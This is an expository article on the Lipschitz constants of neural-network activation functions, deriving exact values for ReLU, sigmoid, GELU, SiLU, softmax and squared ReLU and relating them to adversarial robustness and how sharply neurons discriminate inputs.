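# Lipschitz constants of activation functions: how sharply neurons tell inputs apart, and what this means for robustness

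## What a Lipschitz constant is

A Lipschitz constant is a number that limits how much a function can stretch the difference between two inputs. If the constant is 3, inputs that are 1 apart give outputs at most 3 apart, and inputs 0.1 apart give outputs at most 0.3 apart. This matters in machine learning because a neural network is a function, for example from the pixels of a photograph to a label, and anyone who relies on the label will want to know how small a change in the pixels could alter it. Each neuron in the network passes its result through a simple function called the activation function. This function usually takes one number and returns one number, and its Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope of its graph.

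### Neurons, layers and class scores

An artificial neuron turns a list of numbers into a single number. It has one weight for each input and one further number, the bias. From inputs x₁ to x_d it first computes the pre-activation, a weighted sum plus the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The neuron then outputs σ(z), where σ is the activation function. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, credit this model to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who meant it to describe a biological neuron mathematically. If σ is a step function (0 for negative numbers, 1 from zero upwards), the neuron "fires" once the weighted sum reaches −b. Modern networks mostly use activation functions without a jump. A very common one is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5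 has pre-activation −0.5 for the inputs (1, 3), so it outputs 0. For the inputs (2, 3), the pre-activation and the output are both 1.5.

A layer is a group of neurons that share the same inputs. If the weights of each neuron form one row of a matrix W, and the biases form a vector b, the layer computes Wx + b and then applies σ to every entry. In a feedforward network, the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into categories. Its final outputs are the class scores, one per category, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score.

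A classifier's predicted class jumps when an input crosses from one category to another, however small the step. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz limits, therefore points out that no classifier that ever changes its answer can satisfy a Lipschitz condition in the strict sense. When researchers speak of a classifier's Lipschitz constant, they mean that of its class scores.

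### The largest ratio, and the steepest slope

Take a function f of one variable and two different inputs x and y. The ratio

|f(x) − f(y)| / |x − y|

is the factor by which f stretches or shrinks the gap between them. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, define the Lipschitz constant as the supremum of this ratio over all pairs, meaning the smallest number that no ratio exceeds. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, use an equivalent wording: the constant is the smallest L for which |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| holds for every x and y. The condition goes back to 1864, when the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, in *De explicatione per series trigonometricas instituenda functionum unius variabilis arbitrariarum*, required the change in a function over a small step to stay below a constant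 times some positive power of the step; the modern condition sets that power to one.

For ReLU, the inputs 3 and 1 give a ratio of 2/2 = 1. The inputs 3 and −1 give outputs 3 and 0, and a ratio of 3/4. Two negative inputs give a ratio of 0. No pair gives a ratio above 1, so ReLU's constant is 1. The step function has no Lipschitz constant, because the ratio grows without limit as inputs on either side of the step get closer. The inputs −0.001 and 0, for example, give outputs 0 and 1, and a ratio of 1,000.

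Nobody has to check all pairs, because the mean value theorem of calculus ties the ratio to the slope. Suppose f has a slope f′ at every point, and draw a straight line through two points of its graph. By the theorem, the graph has the same slope as that line somewhere in between:

(f(x) − f(y)) / (x − y) = f′(c), for some c between x and y

So no pair can produce a ratio above the steepest slope. Conversely, the slope at a point is the limit of the ratios for pairs that close in on it, which means that the supremum of the ratios cannot fall short of any slope. The two quantities are equal:

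L = sup |f′(z)|

The formula uses an absolute value because a steep fall separates two inputs as well as a steep rise does. It uses a supremum instead of a maximum because some curves approach a limiting steepness without reaching it. In their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) add that the set of permitted inputs must contain the whole straight line between any two of its members. Otherwise, the point c might fall outside the set. An interval of numbers meets this condition.

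The assumption that f has a slope everywhere fails for ReLU. Its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive inputs, but it has no slope at zero, where the graph has a kink. Scaman and Virmaux handle kinks with Rademacher's theorem. Under this theorem, a function that satisfies a Lipschitz condition has a slope everywhere except on a set of zero total length (or zero volume, with several inputs). The supremum of the slope's size over the remaining points is still the Lipschitz constant. This rule works only for functions already known to satisfy a Lipschitz condition. A step function has slope 0 everywhere except at one point, but it has no finite Lipschitz constant because it jumps there.

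Another approach, Clarke's generalised gradient, assigns the kink a set of slopes. The set contains the slopes found arbitrarily close to the kink and everything between them, so for ReLU at zero it is the interval from 0 to 1. The steepest slope in this interval is 1, which ReLU already has just to the right of zero, so the kink does not increase the Lipschitz constant. In *LipBaB*, Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021) extend this argument to entire ReLU networks and conclude that the kinks can be ignored when calculating the constant.

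Software can still compute the wrong slope at kinks. Jordan and Dimakis write the function f(x) = x as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 and so computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. Taking the largest computed slope as the Lipschitz constant would give 2 instead of 1. The error arises because two kinks fall on the same input, and Jordan and Dimakis proved that almost every choice of a ReLU network's weights avoids such coincidences.

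### Measuring differences between vectors

A layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers) and outputs another, so the ratio needs a measure of how long a difference is, called a norm. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The maximum norm is the largest entry in absolute value.

The choice of norm matters in practice for images, as Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) explain in *Adversarial Examples*. A limit on the maximum norm caps the change in each pixel but not the number of pixels changed. Suppose a greyscale image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Shifting every pixel by 0.01 gives a change with maximum norm 0.01 and Euclidean norm 1. Turning one black pixel white gives a change of 1 in both norms. The two changes have the same Euclidean norm, but the first is almost invisible and the second is a white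 dot.

An activation function that acts on each entry separately has the same Lipschitz constant L in either norm, because no entry's difference grows by more than a factor of L, so neither norm of the whole difference does. For the weights, the constant depends on the norm. The bias cancels when we subtract two pre-activation vectors, (Wx + b) − (Wy + b) = W(x − y), so the constant is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. For Euclidean length, this factor is the spectral norm of W, which equals its largest singular value.

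Let W be the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). It sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 9), which increases the length from √2 to √90, a factor of √45, or about 6.71. It sends (1, −1) to (3, −1), a factor of √5, or about 2.24. These are the largest and smallest factors by which W can stretch a vector, because they are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W (W with its rows and columns swapped). WᵀW has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), and its eigenvalues are 45 and 5. The spectral norm of W is the largest stretching factor, about 6.71.

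The same matrix has a different constant in the maximum norm. Bhowmick and colleagues list the rule for this norm beside the Euclidean one: the constant is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, here 4 + 5 = 9. The vector (1, 1) attains this constant because the matrix increases its largest entry from 1 to 9. A Lipschitz constant for a layer or a network therefore means little unless the reader knows which norm was used.

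The slope rule also applies to functions of many variables. Such a function has a matrix of slopes at each point, called the Jacobian, with one entry for each pair of output and input. Scaman and Virmaux give the Lipschitz constant as the supremum of the Jacobian's spectral norm over all points where the Jacobian exists. For a function with one input and one output, the Jacobian is a single number, so the constant is the steepest slope.

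### Constants and bounds, global and local

If L satisfies the Lipschitz inequality, so does every larger number. A Lipschitz bound is any number proved to be at least as large as the Lipschitz constant. For the matrix above, the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) is √50, or about 7.07. It takes one line of arithmetic to compute and is never smaller than the spectral norm. Here it is about 5% larger.

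The literature does not always distinguish the exact Lipschitz constant from an upper bound. Scaman and Virmaux list 1 as the constant of the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function that rises from 0 to 1. Luo and colleagues correct the figure to 1/4. Guarantees based on the old figure remain valid, because 1 is a correct upper bound, but they are weaker than necessary. An underestimate would be worse, because guarantees based on it could be false. The largest ratio found by sampling pairs of inputs is never too high, but it can be too low, because the sample may miss the worst pair. The exact constant of an entire network is usually impractical to compute. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing it is NP-hard even for two layers, meaning that no known method stays fast in all cases as the network grows. Most work on robustness therefore relies on bounds.

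Everything so far concerns the global constant, which covers every possible pair of inputs. A local Lipschitz constant covers only pairs from a stated region, so it can never exceed the global one. ReLU has a global constant of 1, but its local constant is 0 on the negative numbers and 1 on any open interval that includes positive numbers. The function z² has no global constant because its slope, 2z, grows without limit, but its local constant is 2 on the interval from −1 to 1 and 20 on the interval from −10 to 10. For a question about one photograph, a local constant is often more useful, since only the network's behavior on images near that photograph matters.

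### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to alter the predicted class. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found such inputs for deep image classifiers and named them. Brau and colleagues note that Battista Biggio's group independently showed how to evade neural networks and other classifiers in a similar way. They also observe that these changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. Random noise of the same size usually doesn't alter the prediction, so the danger comes from changes in the worst direction, which is also what a Lipschitz constant measures.

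Input changes of the same size can shift a neuron's pre-activation far more in the worst case than in a typical case. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 inputs and each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. If every input with a positive weight rises by 0.01 and every other input falls by 0.01, each change adds 0.001 to the weighted sum, so the pre-activation rises by 10. If each input instead rises or falls at random, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.1, a hundred times smaller. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) uses this effect in an attack that changes every input by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the network's error. One network misclassified 89.4% of the inputs altered in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The paper's hypothesis is that neural networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation", and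 it includes ReLU among the designs that make them so.

To find the weakness, Szegedy and colleagues looked for a number L_k for each layer k such that a change r in the layer's input moves its output by at most L_k times the length of r. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so for an ordinary layer of ReLU neurons, L_k can be the spectral norm of the weight matrix. The product of these numbers bounds how much the whole network can enlarge a change in its input. In AlexNet, the image classifier that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, they found that the first layer already had a bound of 2.75 and the fifth had a bound of 11.

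Those figures are consistent with the existence of adversarial examples but do not establish what causes them. They are upper bounds, so a layer with a bound of 11 may never stretch a difference between real images by nearly that much. Szegedy and colleagues inferred that small enough bounds rule out adversarial examples, but not that large bounds show they exist.

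## The constants of common activation functions

Most common activation functions have a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The sigmoid's constant is 1/4, and those of GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, are slightly above 1. The table gives each function's formula, its slope range (the interval from its smallest slope to its largest), its constant, and the pre-activation z at which it is steepest.

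| Function | Formula | Slope range | Lipschitz constant | Steepest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 to 1 | 1 | every z > 0 |
| Leaky ReLU (0 < α < 1) | max(αz, z) | α to 1 | 1 | every z > 0 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 0 to 1/4 | 1/4 | z = 0 |
| Tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | 0 to 1 | 1 | z = 0 |
| Softplus | ln(1 + eᶻ) | 0 to 1 | 1 | no z; the slope approaches 1 as z grows |
| ELU (0 < α ≤ 1) | z if z > 0, otherwise α(eᶻ − 1) | 0 to 1 | 1 | every z > 0 |
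| SiLU (Swish) | z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | −0.100 to 1.100 | about 1.100 | z ≈ 2.399 |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | −0.129 to 1.129 | about 1.129 | z = √2 ≈ 1.414 |
| Sine | sin z | −1 to 1 | 1 | every multiple of π |

Leaky ReLU and ELU (exponential linear unit) differ from ReLU only for negative inputs, where leaky ReLU keeps a small slope α and ELU levels off towards −α. Luo and colleagues give the constant of both as max(1, α), which is 1 for the usual choices of α. An ELU with α = 2 has a constant of 2, because its slope approaches 2 as the input approaches zero from below. The slope of the sine is cos z, which ranges from 1 at z = 0 to −1 at z = π.

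### The sigmoid, tanh and softplus

Write s for the sigmoid's output, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Its slope is e⁻ᶻ/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)², and since 1 − s equals e⁻ᶻ/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), this simplifies to

s′(z) = s(1 − s)

The factors s and 1 − s always add up to 1, and the product of two positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The slope therefore peaks at 1/4, where s = 1/2 and z = 0. It falls to about 0.105 at z = ±2 and 0.0066 at z = ±5.

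The constant of tanh follows from the identity tanh(z) = 2·sigmoid(2z) − 1. Doubling the input doubles the slope and doubling the output doubles it again, so tanh is four times as steep as the sigmoid at zero, with a slope of 1. The slope of softplus, a smoothed ReLU, is the sigmoid itself. That slope is 0.99995 at z = 10 but never reaches 1, so softplus's constant of 1 is a supremum rather than a maximum.

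### Why GELU and SiLU exceed 1

SiLU (sigmoid linear unit) and GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) both multiply their input z by a gate, a number that rises from 0 to 1 as z increases. The gate is sigmoid(z) in SiLU and Φ(z) in GELU, where Φ(z) is the probability that a random number from the standard normal distribution falls below z. By the product rule, each function's slope is the gate plus z times the slope of the gate.

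The slope of Φ is the normal density φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π), so GELU has the slope

g(z) = Φ(z) + zφ(z)

To find the peak of g, differentiate once more, using φ′(z) = −zφ(z):

g′(z) = 2φ(z) − z²φ(z) = φ(z)(2 − z²)

The density is positive everywhere, so g rises between −√2 and √2 and falls outside that interval. Far to the left g tends to 0 and far to the right it tends to 1. Its highest value is therefore

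g(√2) = Φ(√2) + √2·φ(√2) ≈ 0.92135 + 0.20755 = 1.12890

For SiLU, the same two steps give

g(z) = s + z·s(1 − s)

g′(z) = s(1 − s)(2 + z(1 − 2s))

The slope peaks where z(2s − 1) = 2. Since 2s − 1 equals tanh(z/2), the condition becomes z·tanh(z/2) = 2, which has to be solved numerically. The positive solution is z* ≈ 2.3994. Putting 2s − 1 = 2/z* back into g(z) cancels most of the terms and leaves

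g(z*) = 1/2 + z*/4 ≈ 1.0998

Luo and colleagues derive both constants this way, and *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (2026) gives the same figure for SiLU.

GELU and SiLU have Lipschitz constants above 1. Their graphs meet the line y = z at zero and approach it again as z grows, but they lie below it in between because the gate is less than 1. To close that gap, they must rise more steeply than the line, whose slope is 1, over some interval.

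A similar argument explains the negative slopes. GELU and SiLU are both close to 0 when z is very negative, below 0 for all z < 0, and exactly 0 at z = 0, so as z increases they must first fall and then rise. GELU falls until z ≈ −0.75, where its output is about −0.17, and SiLU falls until z ≈ −1.28, where its output is about −0.28.

Both slopes satisfy g(−z) = 1 − g(z), so each rises above 1 by as much as it falls below 0. For example, GELU's slope is 1.129 at √2 and −0.129 at −√2. Some methods for bounding whole networks, including one by Scaman and Virmaux, assume slopes between 0 and 1 and need adjustment to handle either function.

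### Softmax acts on a whole vector

Softmax converts a list of n scores into n probabilities, usually at the end of a classifier:

softmax(z)ᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

Raising one score increases its own probability and lowers all the others, so a single slope cannot describe the function, and the constant has to come from its Jacobian. Writing s₁ to sₙ for the probabilities, Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function*, give its entries as

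sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) on the diagonal, and −sᵢsⱼ elsewhere

When softmax takes two equal scores, both probabilities are 1/2, and the Jacobian has rows (1/4, −1/4) and (−1/4, 1/4). It maps the change (1, −1) to (1/2, −1/2), halving it. It maps (1, 1) to zero, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that softmax multiplies the distance between any two score vectors by at most 1/2, in every p-norm with p ≥ 1. The p-norm of a vector raises the absolute value of each entry to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. It is the sum of absolute values for p = 1 and the Euclidean norm for p = 2, and it tends to the maximum norm as p goes to infinity.

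The proof begins with the maximum norm, for which the stretching factor of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. In row i, the diagonal entry contributes sᵢ(1 − sᵢ). The other entries together contribute sᵢ times the sum of the remaining probabilities, which is also sᵢ(1 − sᵢ). The row sum is therefore 2sᵢ(1 − sᵢ), which is at most 1/2 because sᵢ(1 − sᵢ), like the sigmoid's slope, is at most 1/4.

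For p = 1, the stretching factor is the largest column sum. The Jacobian is symmetric, so its columns have the same sums as its rows and the limit is again 1/2. An interpolation inequality then covers every p in between. For any square matrix A,

‖A‖ₚ ≤ ‖A‖₁^(1/p) · ‖A‖∞^(1 − 1/p)

where ‖A‖ₚ is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector in the p-norm. With 1/2 as the limit for both norms on the right, the two exponents add up to 1 and the product is at most 1/2.

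Softmax attains this value in the ℓ1 and maximum norms whenever one probability is 1/2. Nair gives the scores (ln(n − 1), 0, …, 0) as an example. For ten classes, the first score is ln 9 ≈ 2.197, so the first class has probability 1/2 and each of the others has probability 1/18.

For the norms in between, including the Euclidean norm, two equal scores attain 1/2 if there are only two classes. With three or more, the matrix reaches 1/2 only if two probabilities are exactly 1/2 and the rest are exactly 0. Softmax can only approach this limit, because exponentials are positive and so its outputs are never exactly 0. Nair took ten scores, two at 0 and eight at −20, and moved them by a distance of 0.0001 in the worst direction. The ratio of output change to input change was about 0.49999995.

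In the Euclidean norm there is also a shorter proof, which Luo and colleagues give. The Jacobian's spectral norm is the largest value, over all changes v of length 1, of

s₁v₁² + … + sₙvₙ² − (s₁v₁ + … + sₙvₙ)²

This is the variance of a random quantity that takes the value vᵢ with probability sᵢ. A quantity confined to an interval of width w has variance at most w²/4. The entries of a vector of length 1 differ by at most √2, so this variance is at most 1/2.

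Trained networks come close to the worst case. Nair fed 100 prompts from each of two datasets to the language models GPT-2 and Qwen3. Their attention layers use softmax to weigh the parts of a text against one another, and Nair added small random changes to the scores that enter it. On one dataset, the largest ratios of output change to input change were 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3. For the class scores of the image classifier ResNet-50, the ratios stayed well below 1/2. However, random changes to hundreds of scores seldom point in the worst direction, so this result does not show that ResNet-50's softmax is less sensitive in the worst case.

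### Published values that differ from the constant

Many papers list 1 as the constant for softmax, just as Scaman and Virmaux list 1 for the sigmoid. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) takes the softmax value from Gao and Pavel, and Nair names nine papers that assume it. The bound is loose because of one step in Gao and Pavel's proof. They start from the variance expression above, drop the subtracted square, and bound the remaining term by the largest possible probability, which is 1. But when one probability is close to 1, the dropped square can nearly cancel that term. For example, with probabilities close to (1, 0) and the change (1, 0), the remaining term is almost 1, while the full expression is almost 0. *Diffusion Transformer Captures Spatial-Temporal Dependencies* (2024) also gets a bound of 1, but does so by bounding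 the Jacobian's Frobenius norm.

A Lipschitz bound of 1 is valid but loose for both functions. Using 1 for the sigmoid in a bound that multiplies the constants of all layers makes the result too large by a factor of 4 per sigmoid layer, or about a million (4¹⁰) after ten layers.

For softmax, the constants 1/2 and 1 differ only by a factor of 2, but the choice between them can decide whether a guarantee applies. Nair considers an algorithm for two-player games in which each player repeatedly responds to the other through a softmax. The matrix A contains the payoffs, and a parameter τ controls how evenly the players spread their choices. The algorithm is certain to converge if each round shrinks every difference between strategies. With the constant 1/2, a round multiplies these differences by at most ‖A‖²/(4τ²), so any τ above ‖A‖/2 guarantees convergence. With a constant of 1, the same argument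 would give a threshold twice as large.

Other published values are too low. Nair writes that Xu and colleagues (2022) reported 1/4 for softmax. But moving the scores from (0, 0) to (0.1, −0.1) changes the probabilities from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.5498, 0.4502). The probabilities move about 0.498 times as far as the scores, so the constant must be at least that large.

In *CertViT*, Gupta and Verma (2023) read GELU's constant off a graph of its slope as 1.12 and used that value in robustness guarantees for image transformers. The true constant is 1.1289, so 1.12 is not a valid bound. It is 0.8% too small for each GELU, which makes the product of the activation constants about 9% too small in a transformer with twelve GELU layers. The guarantees may well be true, since Gupta and Verma describe their overall bound as very loose, but their argument does not prove them. *Aggregation Buffer* (2025)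 computes the peak slope from the formula and rounds it up to 1.13, which is a valid bound. Constants used in a guarantee should be rounded up, as the table does for GELU and SiLU.

### Gain and the threshold limit

A gain is a factor b > 0 that multiplies the pre-activation before the activation function receives it. By the chain rule, σ(bz) has the slope b·σ′(bz), so the gain multiplies the Lipschitz constant by b. For the sigmoid,

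the constant of sigmoid(bz) is b/4

The sigmoid has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4. Multiplying its input by a gain b multiplies this constant by b, so a gain of 4 raises it to 1 and a gain of 100 raises it to 25. Multiplying all of a neuron's weights and its bias by b has the same effect, so the sigmoid's small constant does not keep a neuron's response gentle if the weights can grow freely during training.

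The output still rises by only 1 in total, so a steeper rise must be narrower. With b = 1, the slope is more than half its maximum when z is within about 1.76 of zero. With b = 100, that distance is about 0.018. Outside that range the neuron soon saturates, which limits how much a higher gain can help it tell inputs apart.

As b goes to infinity, sigmoid(bz) approaches a threshold function that is 0 for negative z, 1/2 at zero, and 1 for positive z. The Lipschitz constant of sigmoid(bz) is b/4, which is finite for every b but grows without bound. The threshold function has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps at zero.

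Softmax's constant also scales with its input, becoming λ/2 when all the scores are multiplied by a factor λ, the inverse temperature. Nair checked this on a simulated cart that balances a pole by choosing between two actions with softmax. With λ = 4, the measured ratio reached 1.9996, against a limit of 2. Gao and Pavel note that as λ goes to infinity, softmax puts all the probability on the highest score, provided there is no near-tie. The probabilities then jump whenever a different score becomes the highest.

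A gain applied only inside the gate does not change the constant. The general form of Swish is z·sigmoid(bz), and SiLU is the case b = 1. Since z·sigmoid(bz) equals SiLU(bz)/b, the gain multiplies the slope by b and the division cancels this, so the constant is about 1.0998 for every positive b. As b goes to infinity, the function tends to ReLU, whose constant is 1. The part of the graph with slope above 1 moves toward zero but stays just as steep, and it disappears only in the limit.

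### Squared ReLU

Some networks use the square of ReLU, which returns z² for positive z and 0 otherwise. It has no jumps or kinks, but like z², it has no global Lipschitz constant because its slope, 2·ReLU(z), grows without limit. The inputs 10 and 11 give outputs 100 and 121, which are 21 times as far apart as the inputs. For the inputs 1,000 and 1,001, the outputs are 2,001 times as far apart.

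On the interval from −R to R, the squared ReLU has a local Lipschitz constant of 2R. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) uses this to bound networks of squared ReLUs layer by layer. The method has to track the largest value that can enter each layer and the largest stretching factor so far. For example, in a chain of three single neurons with weight 1, bias 0 and inputs between −2 and 2, the output after the first neuron is at most 4 and the stretching factor is at most 2·2 = 4. After the second, the output is at most 16 and the factor at most 2·4·4 = 32. After the third, the factor is at most 2·16·32 = 1,024. These bounds are exact here because the three neurons together compute z⁸ for positive z, which has slope 8·2⁷ = 1,024 at z = 2.

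Another way to obtain a bound is to limit the size of the input inside the network itself. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) analyses a block that applies a weight matrix W₁, then squared ReLU, then a second matrix W₂. For an input z, the spectral norm of the block's Jacobian is at most

2‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖·(r‖z‖ + β)

where ‖W₁‖ and ‖W₂‖ are spectral norms, r is the length of the longest row of W₁, and β is the largest positive bias (or 0 if there is none). The factor ‖z‖ rules out a global bound. If a normalisation step first rescales the input so that its length cannot exceed a fixed value, the block as a whole does have one. The bound depends on W₁ twice, through its spectral norm and through its longest row, so with no positive biases, doubling W₁ makes the bound four times as large. With ordinary ReLU, it would only double.

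## What slope says about one neuron's discrimination

A function with a large Lipschitz constant can map two nearby inputs to widely separated outputs, so the constant can serve as a measure of how sharply a neuron tells inputs apart. In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) call it "an estimate of how sharp the discrimination between inputs" is at a single neuron. They study networks in which some neurons break down. The error from a broken neuron passes through the activation functions of later layers, each of which can multiply it by up to the Lipschitz constant, so a low constant lets the network tolerate more failures. However, they argue that less discriminating neurons may take longer to train and that the network may need more of them.

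A neuron with a steeper activation function is better at telling apart inputs that lie close together near the function's steepest point, provided that the noise enters after the function. In other cases, a steeper function may discriminate no better, or far worse.

### Output difference relative to noise

A difference of 0.05 between two outputs is easy to detect if the rest of the network reads them to three decimal places. It is of little use if an analogue chip adds noise of size 1. Discrimination is therefore the output difference divided by the size of the readout noise. For two pre-activations x and y,

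D = |σ(x) − σ(y)| / ν_out

where ν_out is the standard deviation of the noise that enters after the activation function. Suppose this noise is Gaussian and the two pre-activations are equally likely. The best guess from a noisy output is then whichever pre-activation has the nearer noise-free output, and this guess is wrong with probability Φ(−D/2), where Φ is the same normal probability as in GELU. The error rate is 50% for D = 0, about 16% for D = 2 and 0.6% for D = 5.

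The Lipschitz inequality puts a ceiling on discrimination:

D ≤ L·|x − y| / ν_out

The range of the function sets a second ceiling on D. If all its outputs lie within an interval of length R, D cannot exceed R/ν_out, however far apart the inputs are. The two ceilings are equal when |x − y| = R/L, which is 4 for the sigmoid. Below that distance the Lipschitz constant gives the tighter limit, and above it the range does. Neither limits how small D can be.

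### The sigmoid at two gains

The sigmoid has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4, and multiplying its input by 10 raises the constant to 2.5. The constant does not measure discrimination, because sigmoid(10z) does not separate every pair of pre-activations ten times as well as sigmoid(z). The table compares the output differences of both functions and ReLU for four pairs.

| Pre-activations | sigmoid(z) | sigmoid(10z) | ReLU |
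|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.462 | 0.1 |
| 1.9 and 2.1 | 0.021 | 0.000000005 | 0.2 |
| −2.1 and −1.9 | 0.021 | 0.000000005 | 0 |
| −2 and 2 | 0.762 | 1.000 | 2 |

For the pair around zero, the claim nearly holds. With readout noise of 0.01, the gain raises D from 5 to 46, close to the ceiling of 50. The pair 1.9 and 2.1 is just as far apart and has the same ceilings, but the gain lowers its D from 2.1 to about 0.0000005. The error rate of the best guess rises from 15% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Even without noise, a computer that stores outputs as 32-bit floating-point numbers loses the difference, because it rounds both outputs of sigmoid(10z) to exactly 1.

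The steeper function has the larger slope only when z is within about 0.37 of zero. Everywhere else, the gentler function separates neighbouring inputs better. Both functions separate −2 and 2 well, since these inputs lie on opposite sides of the steep region. The tenfold increase in the Lipschitz constant widens the difference between their outputs by less than a third.

Comparing different activation functions by their constants is also unreliable, because the constant describes a function only where it is steepest, and many inputs may lie far from there. Tanh and ReLU both have a constant of 1, but the inputs 5 and 6 give outputs 1 apart after ReLU and only 0.00008 apart after tanh. GELU has a larger constant than tanh, about 1.129, yet its outputs for −0.6 and −0.9 differ by only 0.001, because these inputs lie on either side of its minimum. Tanh separates the same two inputs by 0.18.

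### A limited range leaves little room for steepness

Any increasing function with a limited range faces the same trade-off as the sigmoid, which discriminates between inputs better near zero than far from it.

Let σ be an increasing function whose outputs span a range R, and let A be the set of pre-activations where its slope is at least s. The slope of an increasing function is never negative, so the rise that takes place on A cannot exceed the total rise, which is at most R. It is also at least s times the total length of A, written |A|:

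s·|A| ≤ ∫_A σ′(z) dz ≤ R

|A| ≤ R/s

A function that rises from 0 to 1 can therefore have a slope of 1 or more on a set of total length at most 1, and a slope of 10 or more on a set of total length at most 0.1. The same inequality holds for functions with kinks or jumps, by a theorem of Lebesgue. A ramp that rises by R, with slope s over one interval of length R/s and slope 0 elsewhere, reaches the limit exactly. The sigmoid stays below the limit. For example, its slope is at least 1/8 on an interval of length 3.53, while the limit for that slope is 8.

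Increasing a sigmoid's gain moves its distinguishable inputs closer together but does not increase their maximum number. Suppose two outputs must be at least 0.05 apart for the rest of the network to distinguish them. The sigmoid's outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1, so at most 20 can be that far apart, for example 0.025, 0.075 and so on up to 0.975. The pre-activations that produce these 20 outputs run from −3.66 to 3.66 with a gain of 1, and from −0.366 to 0.366 with a gain of 10.

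ReLU avoids the trade-off because its range is infinite. It preserves the full difference between two positive inputs and removes any difference between two negative ones. If one input is negative and the other positive, it keeps only the part of their difference that lies above zero, as with −0.1 and 0.1 in the table. The sine avoids the trade-off by falling as often as it rises. It stays between −1 and 1 and is steep over much of the line, but it gives the same output for 0, π and 2π.

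In *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017) switched off neurons in random networks with four layers of four neurons and measured how the resulting output error changed with the activation function's constant K. With ReLU scaled to slope K, which has unlimited range, the error grew as K⁴. With sigmoids, which have limited range, it followed that pattern only while K was far below 1, and then levelled off. They attribute the difference to the width of the steep region, which shrinks as K grows for the sigmoid but always covers every positive input for ReLU.

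### Weights can do the work of gain

The activation function is only half of a neuron. For two input vectors x and y, a neuron with weight vector w has pre-activations that differ by w·(x − y), the sum of the products of matching entries. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|w·(x − y)| ≤ ‖w‖·‖x − y‖

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. The two sides are equal when x − y points along w. As the input varies, the pre-activation of a neuron with non-zero weights passes through every real number, including those where the activation function is steepest, or as close to steepest as it gets. The constant of the whole neuron is therefore exactly

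L·‖w‖

A sigmoid neuron with weights (3, 4) has a Lipschitz constant of 5/4, because the weight vector has length 5 and the sigmoid's maximum slope is 1/4. A neuron with weights (0.3, 0.4), a bias a tenth as large and a gain of 10 computes the same function, so its steeper activation function doesn't make it better at telling inputs apart.

The weights also determine which differences the neuron can detect. With weights (3, 4), the inputs (0, 0) and (4, −3) give the same pre-activation because 3·4 − 4·3 = 0. No activation function, however steep, can tell them apart.

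Larger weights can make up for an activation function's shallow slope, so the predicted drawback of a low Lipschitz constant applies mainly when something keeps the weights small. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui discuss small weights as a second way to contain errors, which also requires more neurons.

El Mhamdi and colleagues later tested whether steeper activation functions make training easier. They trained networks 100 times at each of nine values of K between 0.1 and 0.3, and counted the passes through the training data needed to reach a target precision. The count varied with the random starting weights, with a standard deviation about as large as its mean. They concluded that the results contradict the intuition that steeper is easier, and reported a "sweet spot" for K. The average of 100 such runs has a standard error of about a tenth of its value, so a large and steady benefit from steepness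 should have been visible.

A sweet spot has an explanation that does not involve discrimination. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight by a small step, the learning rate η times the slope of the network's error E with respect to that weight. Suppose the neuron has a gain g, so that its effective weights are v = gw. By the chain rule, the slope of E with respect to w is g times its slope with respect to v. One step therefore changes w by −ηg·∂E/∂v, and changes the effective weights by g times as much:

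Δv = −ηg²·∂E/∂v

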